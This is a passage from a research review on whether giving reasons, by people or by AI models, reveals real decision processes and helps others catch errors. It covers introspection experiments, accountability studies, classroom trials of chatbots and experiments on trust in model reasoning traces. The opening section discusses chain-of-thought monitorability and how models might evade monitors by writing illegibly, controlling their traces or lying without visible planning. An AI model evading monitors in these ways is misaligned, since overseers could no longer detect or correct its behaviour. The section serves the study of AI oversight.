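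They found failures at each of the first three levels. They think Emmons and colleagues' experiments probably reached level 3, which would explain the much better results. They expect traces to be monitorable at that level if the stretch is long enough, except in models that write illegibly or have learned to control what their traces contain, but they haven't yet shown this.

The same distinction may explain a result that seems to conflict with the necessity argument. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two small reasoning models and found that their traces were less monitorable on harder test questions. If hard tasks force models to show their reasoning, one might expect the traces to be more monitorable. But most of the tests used hints, and a harder question doesn't make its hint harder to use.

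Developers can sometimes make misbehaviour harder. METR gives the example of a model that can tell a lie in a single pass, without writing anything down first. If investigators question two copies separately, both have to tell the same lie, which is much more likely to require planning in the trace.

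## Faithfulness in people: whether the reasons given were the real ones

Researchers plant hints to see whether a language model will acknowledge what changed its answer. Psychologists ran similar tests on people decades earlier. In an experiment published in 1931, Norman Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set one of the cords swinging. The person typically solved the problem within 45 seconds by tying a weight to one cord, swinging it like a pendulum and catching it while holding the other.

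Even after persistent questioning about how they got the idea, slightly less than a third of Maier's participants mentioned his hint, the moving cord. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) recounts that one participant, a psychology professor, described imagining monkeys swinging from trees.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

In the best known of their own experiments, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when asked directly whether position might have affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it.

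In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", then did tasks such as naming a detergent. Memorising the pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answers (here, "Tide") from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

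Some of those students were probably right. If 10% would have given the expected answer anyway, the word pairs account for only about half of the 20% who gave it. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that the influence they were studying may often have been only one of several causes, and that some people may have denied it to avoid looking foolish.

They propose that people asked to explain a choice usually don't consult a memory of making it. They judge what would plausibly lead someone to choose that way, and a fine knit is a more plausible reason for liking stockings than their place on a table. If so, someone who didn't make the choice should be able to guess the explanation. To test this, Nisbett and a colleague had women read a long job application in which five details varied, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the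 applicant and said how much each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who hadn't read the application, guessed what effect such details would have.

The two groups gave very similar answers, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. Both were nearly right about what affects a judgement of intelligence, but the women who had read the application did no better than chance at identifying what had made them like the applicant. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even an accurate report is no evidence of self-knowledge unless it is more accurate than an observer's guess. Mayne and colleagues applied a similar standard to language models when they replaced a model's explanations with those of an unrelated model. The job application experiment is weaker than its correlations suggest, though, because each correlation compares averages for only five details, and some of the women may have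 known what had influenced them even if the averages don't show it.

### Explaining a choice nobody made

The stocking experiment shows that position influenced the group's choices, but it can't identify which shoppers gave a false reason. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, avoided this problem with a card trick. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. In some rounds, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter secretly handed over the other photograph instead.

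People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. The figure rises to no more than 26% if it includes everyone who identified a swapped photograph afterwards, even those who also picked out unchanged photographs. People did no better when the two faces looked very different. Of those who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted such a trick if somebody had tried it on them.

Independent raters, who did not know which explanations followed a swap, found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence between those and ordinary ones. Some explanations fit only the face the person had rejected, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman claimed to have chosen her for her dark hair. Others fit the face originally chosen, as when someone praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the swapped photograph.

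People also miss swaps between things they taste and smell. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) had shoppers choose between two jams or two teas, then sample their choice again and explain it. When the researchers secretly swapped the two before the second tasting, shoppers noticed no more than a third of the time overall, and no more than half the time even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

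A person who chose the blonde can't have done so because of the other woman's dark hair, so these experiments show that people can sincerely give a false reason that sounds just like an ordinary one. They don't show how often people do this when nobody has switched the photographs. Someone handed the wrong photograph may simply describe what is in front of them.

Some people may also register the swap without mentioning it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues report signs of this in people's behaviour and pupil size in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. But reluctance to speak up is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Vogel's thesis at Lund University found that people still missed false feedback about their choices when told to look for it.

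People are much more likely to notice that their choice has been swapped if they have had help describing how they made it. Petitmengin and colleagues (2013), in *A first person access*, repeated the card trick but had an expert help some participants describe how they had chosen. Those participants noticed 80% of the swaps. But the guidance may have worked by helping them remember the chosen face, which is easier than knowing why they preferred it.

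### Thinking aloud

A person multiplying 36 by 4 might mutter "six fours are 24, carry the two, three fours are 12, so 144". Asked an hour later how they got the answer, they might say they used the method they learned at school. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that psychologists had wrongly treated these two kinds of report as the same. Someone thinking aloud only has to voice what is already in short-term memory, while someone explaining afterwards has to retrieve it and may fill the gaps with guesses.

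Ericsson and Simon accept Nisbett and Wilson's results but think the questions led participants to guess. The experimenters often asked too late, or asked why participants had done something, which people can answer without trying to remember anything. They also sometimes asked how participants would have behaved under different conditions, which participants couldn't remember because they had never experienced those conditions.

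Ericsson and Simon cite much better results from studies in which people were asked at the right moment. In one, people sorted cards and stated their rule each time, and they put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. But people thinking aloud also leave out steps that practice has made automatic, and they tend to fall silent when a task gets hard. What they say is therefore better evidence of what they considered than of what they didn't. A shopper thinking aloud over the stockings might have mentioned the feel of each pair but not its position, because they had never thought about position.

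Talking might also change the thinking it is supposed to reveal. *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, comparing people who talked during a task with people who worked in silence. Thinking aloud had no detectable effect on how well people did (a correlation of −0.03). People who had to describe or explain what they were doing did better than those who worked in silence. Both kinds of talking tended to make people slower.

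The average effect was zero, but there are exceptions. *How to gain eleven IQ points in ten minutes* (Fox and Charness, 2010) found that thinking aloud improved older adults' scores on a standard test of reasoning with visual patterns. More importantly, the meta-analysis measured performance rather than faithfulness. It removes one objection to thinking aloud, but people could perform just as well while leaving out much of what they were thinking.

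This defence covers few of the reasons that institutions ask for. A pupil who writes down each line of working as they go is close to thinking aloud. But a judge's opinion or a manager's note on a hiring decision is written afterwards for somebody else, and Ericsson and Simon give no grounds for treating such an explanation as a record of how the person decided.

### What people do know about their choices

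Explanations given afterwards can still be accurate. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between two rental homes or two films. The options differed in nine ways, such as a home's size or the traffic nearby. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices.

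For homes, the average correlation between a person's reported and actual weights was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. For films it was 0.57. Many people had made the task easy by relying on a single feature, but excluding them lowered the averages only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

Morris and colleagues also applied Nisbett and Wilson's own standard by comparing participants with outside observers, who saw all of a participant's choices and were paid to work out the weights accurately. The participants still knew their own weights better than the observers did, which is good evidence against the claim that people have no more insight into their choices than an outsider. Morris and colleagues suggest that researchers in the 1970s and 1980s underestimated people's insight partly because they assumed that everyone weighs every feature, when only 40% of the participants in the newer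 study did.

The two sets of results can be reconciled. Size and traffic are sensible reasons for choosing a home, and the researchers listed them for participants to rate, whereas people don't think of stockings' position on a table as a reason for liking them. Nisbett and Wilson expected reports to be accurate when the real influence was noticeable and plausible. An employer worried about the effect of race on hiring therefore has less reason to trust managers' explanations, because managers may not recognise that influence in themselves and would have good reason to deny it.

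A philosophical criticism is that the stocking experiment didn't test introspection at all. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics confuse a mental process with its causes. On this account, a shopper could be right about how they decided, perhaps by comparing the knit of each pair, without knowing what caused the comparison to favour the pair on the right. This may well defend introspection, but it doesn't help the employer, who needs to know the cause.

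### Reasons as arguments for other people

Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, propose that reasoning mainly serves to find arguments that will persuade others and to judge whether other people's arguments are good enough to accept. This would help explain why people give reasons so readily even if they are often poor at reporting why they decided something. On this theory, it makes sense to start with a weak argument and improve it only if somebody objects, but to be much stricter with other people's arguments, since accepting a bad one could mean being misled.

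In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) tested whether people are stricter with others' arguments than with their own. They gave 237 people five short logic problems and asked them to justify their answers. One such problem might say that none of a shop's apples are organic and ask what follows about its fruit. The right answer is that some of the fruit isn't organic, but a tempting wrong answer is that none of it is.

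Participants then saw each problem again, along with a different answer and an argument for it, and could change their minds. The researchers said that these came from another participant, but had written most of the arguments themselves. For one problem, the researchers misreported each participant's earlier answer and presented the participant's real answer and argument as somebody else's. Later, 53% of participants said they had noticed the switch. Of the rest, 56% rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right answers.

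A second experiment, with 174 people, measured how critical they were while writing the arguments. Participants gave a quick answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change the answer. They abandoned 17% of the wrong answers and 13% of the right ones, so writing an argument did little to help them find their mistakes. When their own arguments were presented as someone else's, participants who didn't notice rejected 69% of the arguments for wrong answers and 43% of those for right ones. If a rejection counts as flagging an error, their sensitivity was 69% and their specificity was 57%, which is better than guessing but far from reliable.

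Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a magazine article about the study, points out that people who spotted the trick tended to have done well on the problems. The results exclude them, so some of the remaining participants may not have been paying attention. People may also prefer to stick with an answer they believe is their own, which would raise the number of rejections but wouldn't explain why they rejected more of the bad arguments than of the good ones. A more serious limitation is that participants always saw the argument together with its answer, so some may have recognised the right answer and ignored the argument.

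The results fit Mercier and Sperber's theory but don't depend on it. Trouche and colleagues note that people are generally less critical of arguments whose conclusions they already accept, and people nearly always accept the conclusions of their own arguments. Mascarenhas (2019), in *Review of Mercier and Sperber's The Enigma of Reason*, thinks Mercier and Sperber are too negative about earlier theories of reasoning.

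### Checking a reason without knowing the motive

Mercier and Sperber (2019) point out that a mathematical proof from a scoundrel should convince a competent reader just as well as one from an honest person. They expect a speaker's reputation to affect how hard people try to understand an argument, but not what they conclude after a given amount of effort. In an experiment they describe, people judged equally strong arguments from trusted and distrusted sources, and the source didn't seem to affect their judgments.

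The manager who hired an old friend and credited the friend's interview answers may sincerely believe that explanation. A colleague with a recording of the interviews can still check it. If another candidate's answers showed a better grasp of the market, the stated reason is false, and the colleague can object to the decision without knowing about the friendship. If the friend's answers were the best, the decision has a good justification, but the friendship may still have influenced it, because the manager might have overlooked the same answers from a stranger.

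Reading the note more carefully won't settle that. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect of position by counting which stockings people chose, and no single shopper's explanation would have revealed it. An employer can look for the effect of race similarly, by giving managers applications that are identical except for the name and comparing whom they invite to interview. Because this method compares many decisions, it can reveal a pattern across a company but can rarely prove what decided a particular case.

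## How having to give reasons affects a person's judgement

A manager's note on a hiring decision may leave out the friendship that influenced it. But a manager who expects to write a note may read the applications more carefully, and the company would then make better decisions even if nobody read the note. That would be a benefit to weigh against the costs of requiring reasons (the fifth premise). Writing the note could also make the manager's judgement worse, and someone reading it might never know that it had.

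### When accountability helps

Psychologists study this effect as part of accountability, which is the expectation that one may have to justify one's beliefs or actions to somebody else. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research to find out when accountability reduces bias, when it does nothing and when it makes bias worse. Philip Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of it don't improve judgement. The form that does has three main features:

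- People learn that they will have to explain themselves before they make up their minds.
- They don't know what their audience thinks.
- They answer for how they reached the decision, not for how it turned out.

Each condition removes an easier way of satisfying the audience. If the manager knows that the director prefers internal candidates, the easiest way to satisfy the director is to prefer one too. Sluga, in *Hour of Judgment*, describes an early experiment in which Tetlock asked people for their positions on controversial social issues. People who knew the audience's views shifted their answers towards those views, while those who didn't know wrote private notes that weighed competing considerations in more complex ways.

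The timing of the requirement matters because people tend to give too much weight to the evidence they read first. In another of Tetlock's early experiments, having to justify a judgement reduced this tendency only in people who knew of the requirement before they saw any evidence. Someone who has already taken a position can meet the same requirement by collecting arguments for it. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) calls this bolstering.

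Support for the third condition came partly from experiments on failing projects. According to Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, people who had to answer for their decision process were less likely to keep investing in a project just because they had already spent money on it. One proposed explanation is that people judged on their method feel less stress than people judged on results, because they can avoid blame for a bad result if they can defend how they decided.

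### Later experiments found less

The result on failing projects may not be real. Sluga notes that a later attempt to replicate it failed. That team copied the original procedure as closely as they could, then tried a stronger version on more people, and found no effect either time. Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023), in *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse*, also failed to replicate an earlier finding that accountability makes people less inclined to weigh a possible loss more heavily than an equal gain. They ran three experiments, the last with almost twice as many people as the original, and none showed the effect.

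Bart de Langhe and colleagues reported a more limited benefit in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011). They had people predict a quantity from several clues. People who had to answer for how they made their predictions did better than people who had to answer for the accuracy of those predictions when each clue counted separately, as when every extra room adds the same amount to a flat's rent. They did no better when the clues interacted, as when a balcony adds to the rent only on a quiet street. Sluga repeated the simpler kind of task and found a much smaller difference in the same direction.

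Those experiments compared two kinds of accountability. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, also included people who didn't have to justify anything. In their first experiment, 144 people learned over 250 rounds to judge how poisonous a cartoon bug was from features such as the length of its legs. One group had to explain 20 of their judgements well enough for a stranger to reproduce them. They couldn't tell in advance which 20, so they had reason to think carefully about their method throughout, but they judged no more accurately than the others. A second experiment, in which each clue counted separately, gave the same result. The only effect of having to justify a judgement was that people were less confident in it.

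*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022), a meta-analysis of nine experiments, found no overall difference in performance between people held accountable for their process and those held accountable for their outcomes (−0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.21 to 0.03). Process accountability seemed to help on simple tasks and outcome accountability on complex ones. But only three of the nine tasks counted as simple, and results still varied widely within each group. The published list of experiments also seems to contain mistakes. It shows identical group sizes for two unrelated experiments and nobody in the process group of another, so the split between simple and complex tasks is tentative.

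These findings are also hard to apply to a workplace. Patil and colleagues point out that experimenters usually conceal what they consider a good process, which forces people to prepare for any objection. But real organisations publish their standards and teach them to new staff. A manager who knows that the form has boxes for "experience" and "teamwork" can fill them in, and if the approved procedure is poor, having to follow it will make the decision worse. Patil and colleagues add that small changes of wording, such as "you will be required to explain" in place of "we ask that you explain", can turn a polite request into a demand and may change how people respond.

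Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, discuss this risk for American intelligence analysts, whose agencies had adopted standards such as describing the reliability of sources and the uncertainty of conclusions. The standards are sensible, but critics fear that analysts could come to follow them as a ritual and spend their effort on looking rigorous to their superiors. Tetlock and Mellers also cite evidence that accountable people can be more easily distracted by information of little value. People who expect to be asked whether they considered something have a reason to consider even information they should ignore.

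### Explaining things to oneself

The evidence is better for learners, who often explain a text or a worked solution to themselves with no audience. In a 1994 study, Michelene Chi and colleagues asked 13- and 14-year-olds to explain each line of a passage about the circulation of the blood. These pupils learned more than those who read the passage twice.

Kiran Bisra and colleagues combined 69 comparisons of this kind in 2018. Being prompted to explain raised test results by an average of 0.55 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average learner who received prompts would do better than about 71% of those who didn't. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) breaks the result down by what the prompts asked for:

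| What learners had to do | Average effect (standard deviations) | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Spell out what a concept means | 0.87 | 13 |
| Explain | 0.68 | 12 |
| Justify for another person | 0.43 | 8 |
| Justify | 0.42 | 20 |
| Reflect on their own thinking | 0.19 | 3 |

Justifying something for another person has almost the same effect as simply justifying it, which supports the idea that giving reasons can help even if nobody reads them. Both effects are smaller than the effect of explaining. This difference fits the distinction between working out why something is true and defending an answer, but it may instead be because the figures come from different experiments with different materials.

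These gains may not last. Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr (2017), in *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning*, found small to moderate improvements on tests taken immediately afterwards, but much less evidence of improvement in ordinary classrooms or after a delay. The immediate gains were larger when learners had help producing good explanations.

Learning also differs from deciding. The pupils reading about blood were explaining a correct text, whereas a pupil who explains why the sixes in 16/64 cancel may only become more attached to an invalid rule.

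### When giving reasons makes judgement worse

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, asked 49 students to rate brands of strawberry jam and compared their ratings with experts' ratings. Students who had analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who had just tasted the jams. In a second study, 243 students considered which college courses to take. Some analysed their reasons, and others assessed every feature of every course. Both methods moved students' choices away from expert opinion.

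Experts arguably have no authority over which jam a student enjoys, and the first study was small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the effect has a plausible mechanism. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) suggest that people often form satisfactory preferences when left alone, and that thinking about reasons can change their attitudes if a contrary reason comes to mind. Someone might like a jam for a balance of flavours they can't describe, notice that it is lumpy, and talk themselves out of liking it.

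Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave plausible reasons for preferring a pair of stockings after they had chosen, when the reasons could no longer affect the choice. The jam tasters thought of reasons before judging the jams and seem to have acted on them. This complicates the advice to tell people early that they will have to explain themselves. Early warning gives them time to find a consideration they had missed, but also to replace a good judgement with one that is easier to defend. Which happens probably depends on how well the important considerations can be put into words. A lender can write down a loan applicant's income and debts more fully than a taster can describe flavour.

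Having to explain one's thinking may also make it harder to solve insight problems, in which the solution tends to come suddenly after a period of being stuck. In 1993 Jonathan Schooler and colleagues reported that people who had to put their thoughts into words solved fewer of these problems than people who worked silently, but did no worse on ordinary reasoning problems. The researchers' explanation was that some of the useful thinking can't be verbalised, so talking crowds it out.

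Later evidence gives this limited support. The meta-analysis of thinking aloud by Fox, Ericsson and Best found no average effect on performance, although an average over many tasks could hide harm to a few. Sluga tested two kinds of insight problem. In one, people move a single matchstick to correct a false sum in Roman numerals, so that IV = III + III becomes VI = III + III. In the other, they look for a word that goes with three others, such as "gold" for "fish", "mine" and "rush". If deliberate thinking gets in the way of insight, people who have to answer for their process should do worse than people who have to answer for their results. Sluga found no reliable difference on the matchstick problems and only preliminary signs of a disadvantage on the word problems. People who thought more deliberately did slightly better, if anything. These experiments test Schooler's claim only indirectly,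 because everyone was accountable for something and nobody had to talk while working.

Having to give reasons is most likely to harm people's judgement on tasks they do well without being able to describe how. The risk is small in long multiplication, because the written steps are the method.

### Judges who write before they decide

Judges write reasons throughout their careers, so courts are a natural place to look for benefits. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, write that having to write reasons is expected to make judges deliberate more, and that the prospect of others reading those reasons would keep them closer to the law. They also point out that judges give only brief reasons, or none, for many decisions.

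In his 1995 article *Giving Reasons*, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports, so giving one commits a person to deciding similar cases the same way unless something outweighs that commitment. Suppose a judge allows a late appeal. Writing only "granted" would settle just that case, but adding "because the appellant was in hospital on the day of the deadline" would also cover an appellant who spent that afternoon visiting a friend there. A judge who notices this has to find a narrower reason, such as that the appellant was too ill to write, and then check that it fits the case.

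The pupil's cancelling rule works in the same way. "The answer is 1/4" applies to only one fraction, but a reader can test "you can cancel the sixes" on others, for instance by cancelling the threes in 13/34. Generality also has a drawback, because a judge who has seen one case may commit the court to a rule that turns out badly in others.

Schauer's argument shows what a careful judge could gain from writing reasons, but it doesn't show that judges actually gain it. Liu (2018) tested whether they do in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias*, by giving judges in China information about a defendant that was likely to bias them. Judges who had to write their reasons before deciding were significantly less affected than those who decided straight away.

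In a second study, Liu made judges wait and think before deciding, which had a similar effect. The benefit of writing may therefore come largely from the delay. If so, a court that cared only about this bias could get much of the benefit by requiring a pause. That would take less work than a written opinion, but it would leave an appeal court with nothing to read.

The order of events in the experiment also limits what it shows about ordinary courts, where a judge may decide first and write the opinion later. Trouche and colleagues' participants rarely gave up a wrong answer while writing an argument for it. A trained judge may do so more often, but is also better equipped to defend a bad decision. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, found that factors outside the law influenced incumbent Chinese judges, who could use a range of legal techniques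 to rationalise the result despite having to give reasons.

### When somebody else supplies the reasons

Many judges have law clerks who draft their opinions. In Liu's third study, which was modeled on this practice, letting judges delegate the writing reinforced their biases. A plausible explanation is that a judge who only announces the result never has to struggle with a reason that doesn't support it, and knows that someone else will find one that does.

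A manager who picks a candidate and asks a chatbot to write the justification is in much the same position. Liu's study involved no AI, so it can't show how large the effect would be. But it suggests that a company can receive a full set of well-argued notes and still lose whatever benefit its managers got from writing them, and nothing in the notes would reveal the loss.

The evidence on learners is more direct. QIC-WD's *Self-Explanation in Training* reports a meta-analysis by Bisra and colleagues, which found that explaining something oneself works better than receiving an instructor's explanation. A chatbot can supply unlimited explanations and answers.

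Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a trial at a large Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* gives the design: nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some practised without AI. Others had a version of ChatGPT that would give them answers, and a third group had one set up as a tutor, which gave hints but didn't directly reveal the answer. Afterwards everyone took a test without help. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports the results, compared with students who had no AI:

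| Chatbot | Practice problems solved | Score on the later test |
|---|---|---|
| Gives answers | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Gives hints | 127% more | No difference |

If students without AI solved 30 of 100 practice problems, these figures would mean that students with the answer-giving chatbot solved about 44 and those with the tutor about 68. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have concluded that both groups were learning faster than the rest of the school.

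Bastani and colleagues think students used the answer-giving chatbot as a "crutch". The hint-giving version largely removed the harm, which suggests that the harm came from how the chatbot helped, not from using AI at all. But students who used the hint-giving version more than doubled their practice scores and still learned no more than students working alone. Hints can evidently help someone solve a problem without teaching them to solve the next one.

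The trial tested mathematics after a few sessions, so it can't show what years of such help would do. It also didn't separate reasoning from answers, since a student could copy either. FutureEd describes *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a separate working paper from June 2026, as part of growing evidence that students use AI to skip the mental work that leads to learning, a habit it calls "cognitive surrender". It adds that no single study settles how common this is or how much harm it does.

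Students who skip that work may also become worse at checking a model's answers. A student needs to know how cancelling works to see that a chatbot has wrongly cancelled the threes in 13/34. The students who used the answer-giving chatbot learned less mathematics than those who practised alone.

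## Whether people who read a model's reasoning find its errors

The fourth premise is that people who see the reasoning find more errors. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they knew the basics of these subjects, but few could have solved the problems themselves. Each judged eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

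Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw either DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of it, another model's later argument for the answer, or that model's arguments for and against the answer.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
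| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

People who saw the trace accepted more of the right answers (76.0%, up from 60.9%, according to a second table in the paper) but just as many of the wrong ones, so the trace didn't help them catch errors. With arguments on both sides, people accepted fewer wrong answers than with the trace, but also fewer right ones, so overall accuracy was the same. The two-sided version would suit a reader for whom accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

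Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this contrast. People accepted right answers more often than wrong ones by 6 percentage points with no explanation, and by 21 points with either the trace or the two-sided explanation. "False trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was 47.3% with no explanation, 41.9% with the trace and 40.9% with the two-sided explanation.

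The sample is also small. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the benefit of the two-sided arguments is only about seven judgements, and two groups of that size can differ by up to about 14 points by chance. The rise in acceptance of right answers is just outside that range. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a trace helps people recognise right answers, but it does not suggest that a trace helps them catch wrong ones.

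People were also poor judges of whether the trace had helped them. When they said it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they said it hadn't helped, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly.

### Agreeing more often

Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to follow an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. A preregistered experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), found much the same when it gave people progressively richer advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. With the richest version, people followed 77.4% of the right advice, up from 67.8% with the plainest, but they overrode only 35.4% of the wrong advice, down from 43.8%. These changes are almost exactly what would be expected if people had simply agreed with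 the AI more often, whether or not it was right.

The share of correct decisions still rose, from 61.7% to 66.9%, because most of the advice was right. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had behaved the same way, the share would barely have changed, from 55.8% to 56.4%. A company that measured only overall accuracy could therefore see an improvement from its explanations and miss that its staff were catching fewer errors.

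*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect. The researchers gave 162 people AI-generated answers to questions about three articles on wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place or what it recommended. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could check each answer against the full article, another against the three passages that best matched the answer, and the third against an explanation from a second AI.

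| What people used to check | Time per answer | Answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 71.5% | 85.7% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 64.7% | 83.1% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 86.5% | 80.8% |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the groups differed greatly in how many wrong answers they caught. Judging by the table, people accepted roughly 60% of the wrong answers when they had the AI explanation, 26% when they had the article and 19% when they had the passages. The group with AI explanations also had more trust in the AI that had written the answers.

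The experiment made it hard for explanations to help people find errors, because Irons and colleagues had prompted the second AI to justify each answer but told participants that it would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. Participants also read justifications rather than reasoning traces, though many chatbot users read justifications too.

### When checking is cheaper than solving

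Some explanations do help people catch errors. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. The explanation has to make checking the answer easier than working it out from scratch, but it doesn't have to settle completely whether the answer is right.

Their main example is a maze. Suppose an AI's answer is that the maze has a way out, and it draws the route. Finding a route might mean exploring dozens of dead ends, but a person can check the drawn one just by following it to see whether it crosses a wall. If the route works, the person can accept the answer, and if it doesn't, they can search the maze themselves. The person and the AI together can then do better than either alone, even if the AI is usually less accurate. Without the drawing, the person has to solve the maze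 or take the AI's answer on trust.

A drawn route can prove that there is a way out, but if the route is faulty, another may still exist. The drawing may also be useless if the question changes slightly. If the AI has to pick the nearest of three exits and draws only the route to the one it picked, the person still has to find the shortest routes to the other two. Fok and Weld expect that drawing only this route wouldn't help, but that drawing the shortest route to each exit would.

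Quoting a source helps readers check simple facts. If an AI says Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and quotes a sentence about his birth from a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can check the answer in seconds. Quotations are less useful when the answer depends on a whole document. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that praises the special effects but ends by calling the film terrible. An AI that wrongly classifies the review as positive can highlight the praise, and a reader who looks only at the highlights will probably agree.

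Checking a medical diagnosis is harder still. Suppose a program diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights the part of the image that influenced it most. If the highlighted part is outside the lung, the doctor has good reason to distrust the program. But if it is a shadow inside the lung, the doctor has to decide whether the shadow is cancer, which was the original question. Even a highlight outside the lung doesn't prove the patient is healthy, since the program may be right for the wrong reason. The doctor then has to make the diagnosis unaided, which saves no time.

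Fok and Weld compared this account with earlier experiments on 29 tasks. They judged that the explanations let people verify the answer in five of the tasks, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, people working with the AI did no better than the better of the two alone. In the remaining three, which include two of Bansal's, they did better than both, but so did people who saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and knowing the results could have influenced them.

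Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues provided more direct evidence in 2023 from five studies, which involved 731 people and included a maze task. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), explanations in these studies reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task unaided.

Such an explanation doesn't have to be faithful, since the route through the maze is just as easy to check if the AI guessed that there was a way out and drew the route afterwards. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may be more useful for other purposes, such as finding faults like the asthma rule in a model before anyone relies on it.

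Palod and colleagues' results only partly fit the account. Their participants couldn't easily check a step in a hard physics problem, which would explain why the trace didn't help them catch wrong answers. But among people who said they couldn't solve a problem, accuracy was 58.9% with the trace and 46.7% without it. If that difference is real, the trace helped these readers even though they probably couldn't verify it, perhaps because they noticed wording that suggested uncertainty.

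### Which mistakes readers notice

The effort needed to check reasoning also depends on what is wrong with it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one piece of reasoning, along with a picture, a description of a situation and a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The reasoning was originally sound, but for most participants the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or inserted an invented detail. They asked everyone whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

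| What was wrong with the reasoning | People who flagged an error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.5% |
| A missing step | 39.4% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |

A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and an invented detail by looking at the picture. A missing step is harder to notice because the reader has to work out what should be there. Some readers may also have noticed the gap but thought the step too obvious to need stating. Missing steps matter particularly because they were the most common fault Park and colleagues found in unaltered reasoning from six models.

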